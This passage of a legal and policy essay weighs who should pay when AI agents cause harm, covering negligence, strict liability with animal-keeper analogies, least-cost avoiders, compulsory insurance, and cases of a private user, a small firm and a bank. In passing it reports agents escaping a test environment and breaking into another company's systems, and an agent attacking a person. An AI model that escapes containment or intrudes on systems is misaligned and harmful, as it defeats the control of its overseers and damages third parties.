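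Companies could also weaken this protection. Pearson suggests that a mandatory tutorial could give users enough knowledge to lose it. A developer might then shift liability to its customers by making them watch a short video. This would be unfair if the video only told them to be careful, since general warnings have done little to help people notice an agent's errors.

### Bears, dogs and AI agents

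Another approach is to make users pay for harm whether or not they were careless, as the law does with keepers of dangerous animals. Someone who keeps a bear is strictly liable for the harm it does, but a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was dangerous. Lawyers sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule, because a first bite gives the owner reason to know.

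Pearson rejects both comparisons. A bear is obviously dangerous, while companies market AI products as friendly and easy to use. People have thousands of years of experience with dogs but may not recognise the signs that an AI system is going wrong. Pearson adds that an AI model won't break out of a computer and attack a neighbour's child, "at least, not yet". That is true of physical attacks, but agents have since escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, which makes the comparison with an escaped animal less far-fetched.

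The dog rule fits agents better than the bear rule. If an agent has already deleted the wrong files once, its user has good reason to revoke its permission to delete files. But an agent's fault, unlike a dog's temperament, may be shared by copies that thousands of people use. The developer can learn something about all the copies from one user's accident, but the other users may never hear of it. The developer may also replace the model next week, and the new version may not have the same fault.

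Pearson discusses a proposal by Hilyard Nichols that treats the developer as the animal's owner instead. Under this "one free bite" rule, the developer would be strictly liable only after the agent's first accident. Pearson objects that this ignores the user's part in starting the agent, and Nichols concedes that AI harms are harder to classify than dog bites. If an agent deletes a folder and later a database, a court would have to decide whether the two accidents were the same kind of harm.

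Other scholars base strict liability on the employer's responsibility for staff. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reports that Anat Lior would identify the responsible principal by their involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the agent directly. Lior accepts there may be several principals, including the developer and the deployer, but would place most of the burden on manufacturers. By contrast, *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability to all AI harms, which it compares to the standard for people who use dynamite or tame lions.

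Strict liability gives users a reason to ask whether a task is worth the risk, but it works badly if they can't estimate that risk. Herbosch considers it too inflexible for deployers, though the ideal rule might come close to strict liability in simple cases where deployers have all the relevant information.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Many lawyers and economists would instead place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Pearson thinks this is the company that develops or markets the AI. A cautious user who doesn't know what might go wrong would have to give up many harmless uses, while a developer that understands the system can block a narrower set of actions. One engineer who adds a recycle bin protects every customer, and none of them has to spend 50 minutes a day checking.

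Kolt's test in *Governing AI Agents* adds the ability to pay. A court or legislature would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Relevant facts include who has seen the results of safety tests and who can change the agent's design. The developer is better placed than a private user on most of these points.

The party best placed to act can still differ from one precaution to the next. The overnight user could have set a price limit in seconds, while the developer might not have known what that user normally paid for a hotel. The consultancy could have backed up its client's files more easily than either the user or the developer. Only the developer could have made confirmation of permanent deletions a standard feature for every customer. It is therefore better to look for the easiest precaution that someone failed to take than to assume that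 one party is always the cheapest avoider.

Herbosch proposes a similar division. A victim who never chose to deal with the agent could claim against both the developer and the deployer. The developer would generally face strict liability, while the deployer's share would depend on how well it could judge the risk. Deployers who caused the harm by their own carelessness could not recover their losses from the developer. Herbosch rejects a duty to check every output, because doing so would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

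### Who should buy the insurance?

Insurance can pay a victim even if the person responsible has no money, but only if somebody has bought it. Herbosch suggests combining strict liability with compulsory insurance or public subsidies. One reason is that AI can benefit people who never pay for it, for example when safer cars protect cyclists. If developers and deployers had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit, they might not build or use some systems that would benefit society overall.

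Requiring every user to buy insurance would be hard to enforce, because agents, unlike cars, have no number plates for the police to check. It would be simpler to require providers to insure their users and include the premium in the subscription. People who run free software on their own computers would still fall outside the scheme unless websites required proof of insurance before dealing with their agents.

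In this invented example, the cost of insurance depends heavily on the agent's reliability. With a $500 cap, the expected loss is $10 a day, so an insurer would have to charge at least $3,650 a year. If only one action in a million were harmful, the expected loss would fall to $36.50 a year, or about $3 a month, which a $20 monthly subscription could cover.

Insurance could also make people careless, since someone else would pay for their mistakes. Insurers deal with this by charging careful customers less and making policyholders pay the first part of each claim. They could offer a discount to users who set a spending cap, and refuse to cover agents that can permanently delete files without approval. An insurer is likely to enforce such conditions better than a private user would, because it sees many claims and can learn which precautions work.

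### A private user, a small firm and a bank

Three hypothetical accidents show how differently these rules would work. A private user's agent sends a neighbour's medical details to a school mailing list. A five-person firm's agent deletes a client's only copy of its accounts. A bank's agent wrongly freezes 2,000 customers' accounts.

| Rule | Private user | Small firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays if they ignored an easy setting; otherwise the neighbour may get nothing | Pays if it kept no backups or allowed permanent deletion | Must show careful testing and supervision |
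| Strict liability for users | Pays for a risk they may not have understood | Pays, and one large claim could close it | Pays, and can afford better controls |
| Cheapest avoider | Usually the provider pays | The firm and the provider may share the cost | Often the bank pays, since it configured and tested the agent |
| Compulsory insurance | Affordable if the provider includes it | Protects both the client and the firm | Adds little, since the bank can usually pay |

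Strict liability is easiest to justify for the bank, which chose to use the agent on thousands of customers, can afford to study the risk, and can keep staff on duty all night. Strict liability would be harsh on the private user, who may have no way to discover how often the agent misdirects emails.

The small firm is the hardest case because it makes money from the agent and owes its clients professional care, but may know no more about AI than the private user. A duty to keep backups and restrict deletion would be fair, because a small firm should do both even without an agent. Beyond that, compulsory insurance would suit it better than unlimited strict liability, which might bankrupt the firm before it paid the client.

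### Better agents and careless users

Users will reasonably check an agent less as it becomes more capable, so someone else may have to answer for more of its mistakes. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt draws on the rule that a human agent with special skills must meet a higher standard. By analogy, an agent built for bookkeeping should meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same accounts. A user could then rely more on the bookkeeping agent, and would have more reason to check the general assistant's work.

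Kolt warns that a higher standard could discourage wealthy developers such as OpenAI and Google from building specialised agents, and leave the work to poorer companies that might build less reliable ones. Courts could reduce this risk by looking at the tasks for which a company markets its agent. A company that advertises a general assistant as good at bookkeeping would then have to meet the bookkeeping standard too.

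The main objection to moving liability away from users is that they would take less care. This objection is weaker when users risk their own money or files, because they still have a reason to be careful, and stronger when only strangers get hurt. For example, whoever ran the agent Rathbun apparently lost nothing when it attacked Shambaugh.

A rule can excuse users from constant watching without excusing everything else. Users could remain liable if they turned off a safe default without good reason, ignored a clear alert that reached them while they were awake, or kept using an agent after learning that it had hurt someone. Where insurance covers the rest, they could also pay a small fixed part of any claim, such as the first $200. That would give private users a reason to spend a minute on the settings without ruining them if the agent made a mistake they had no realistic chance of preventing.
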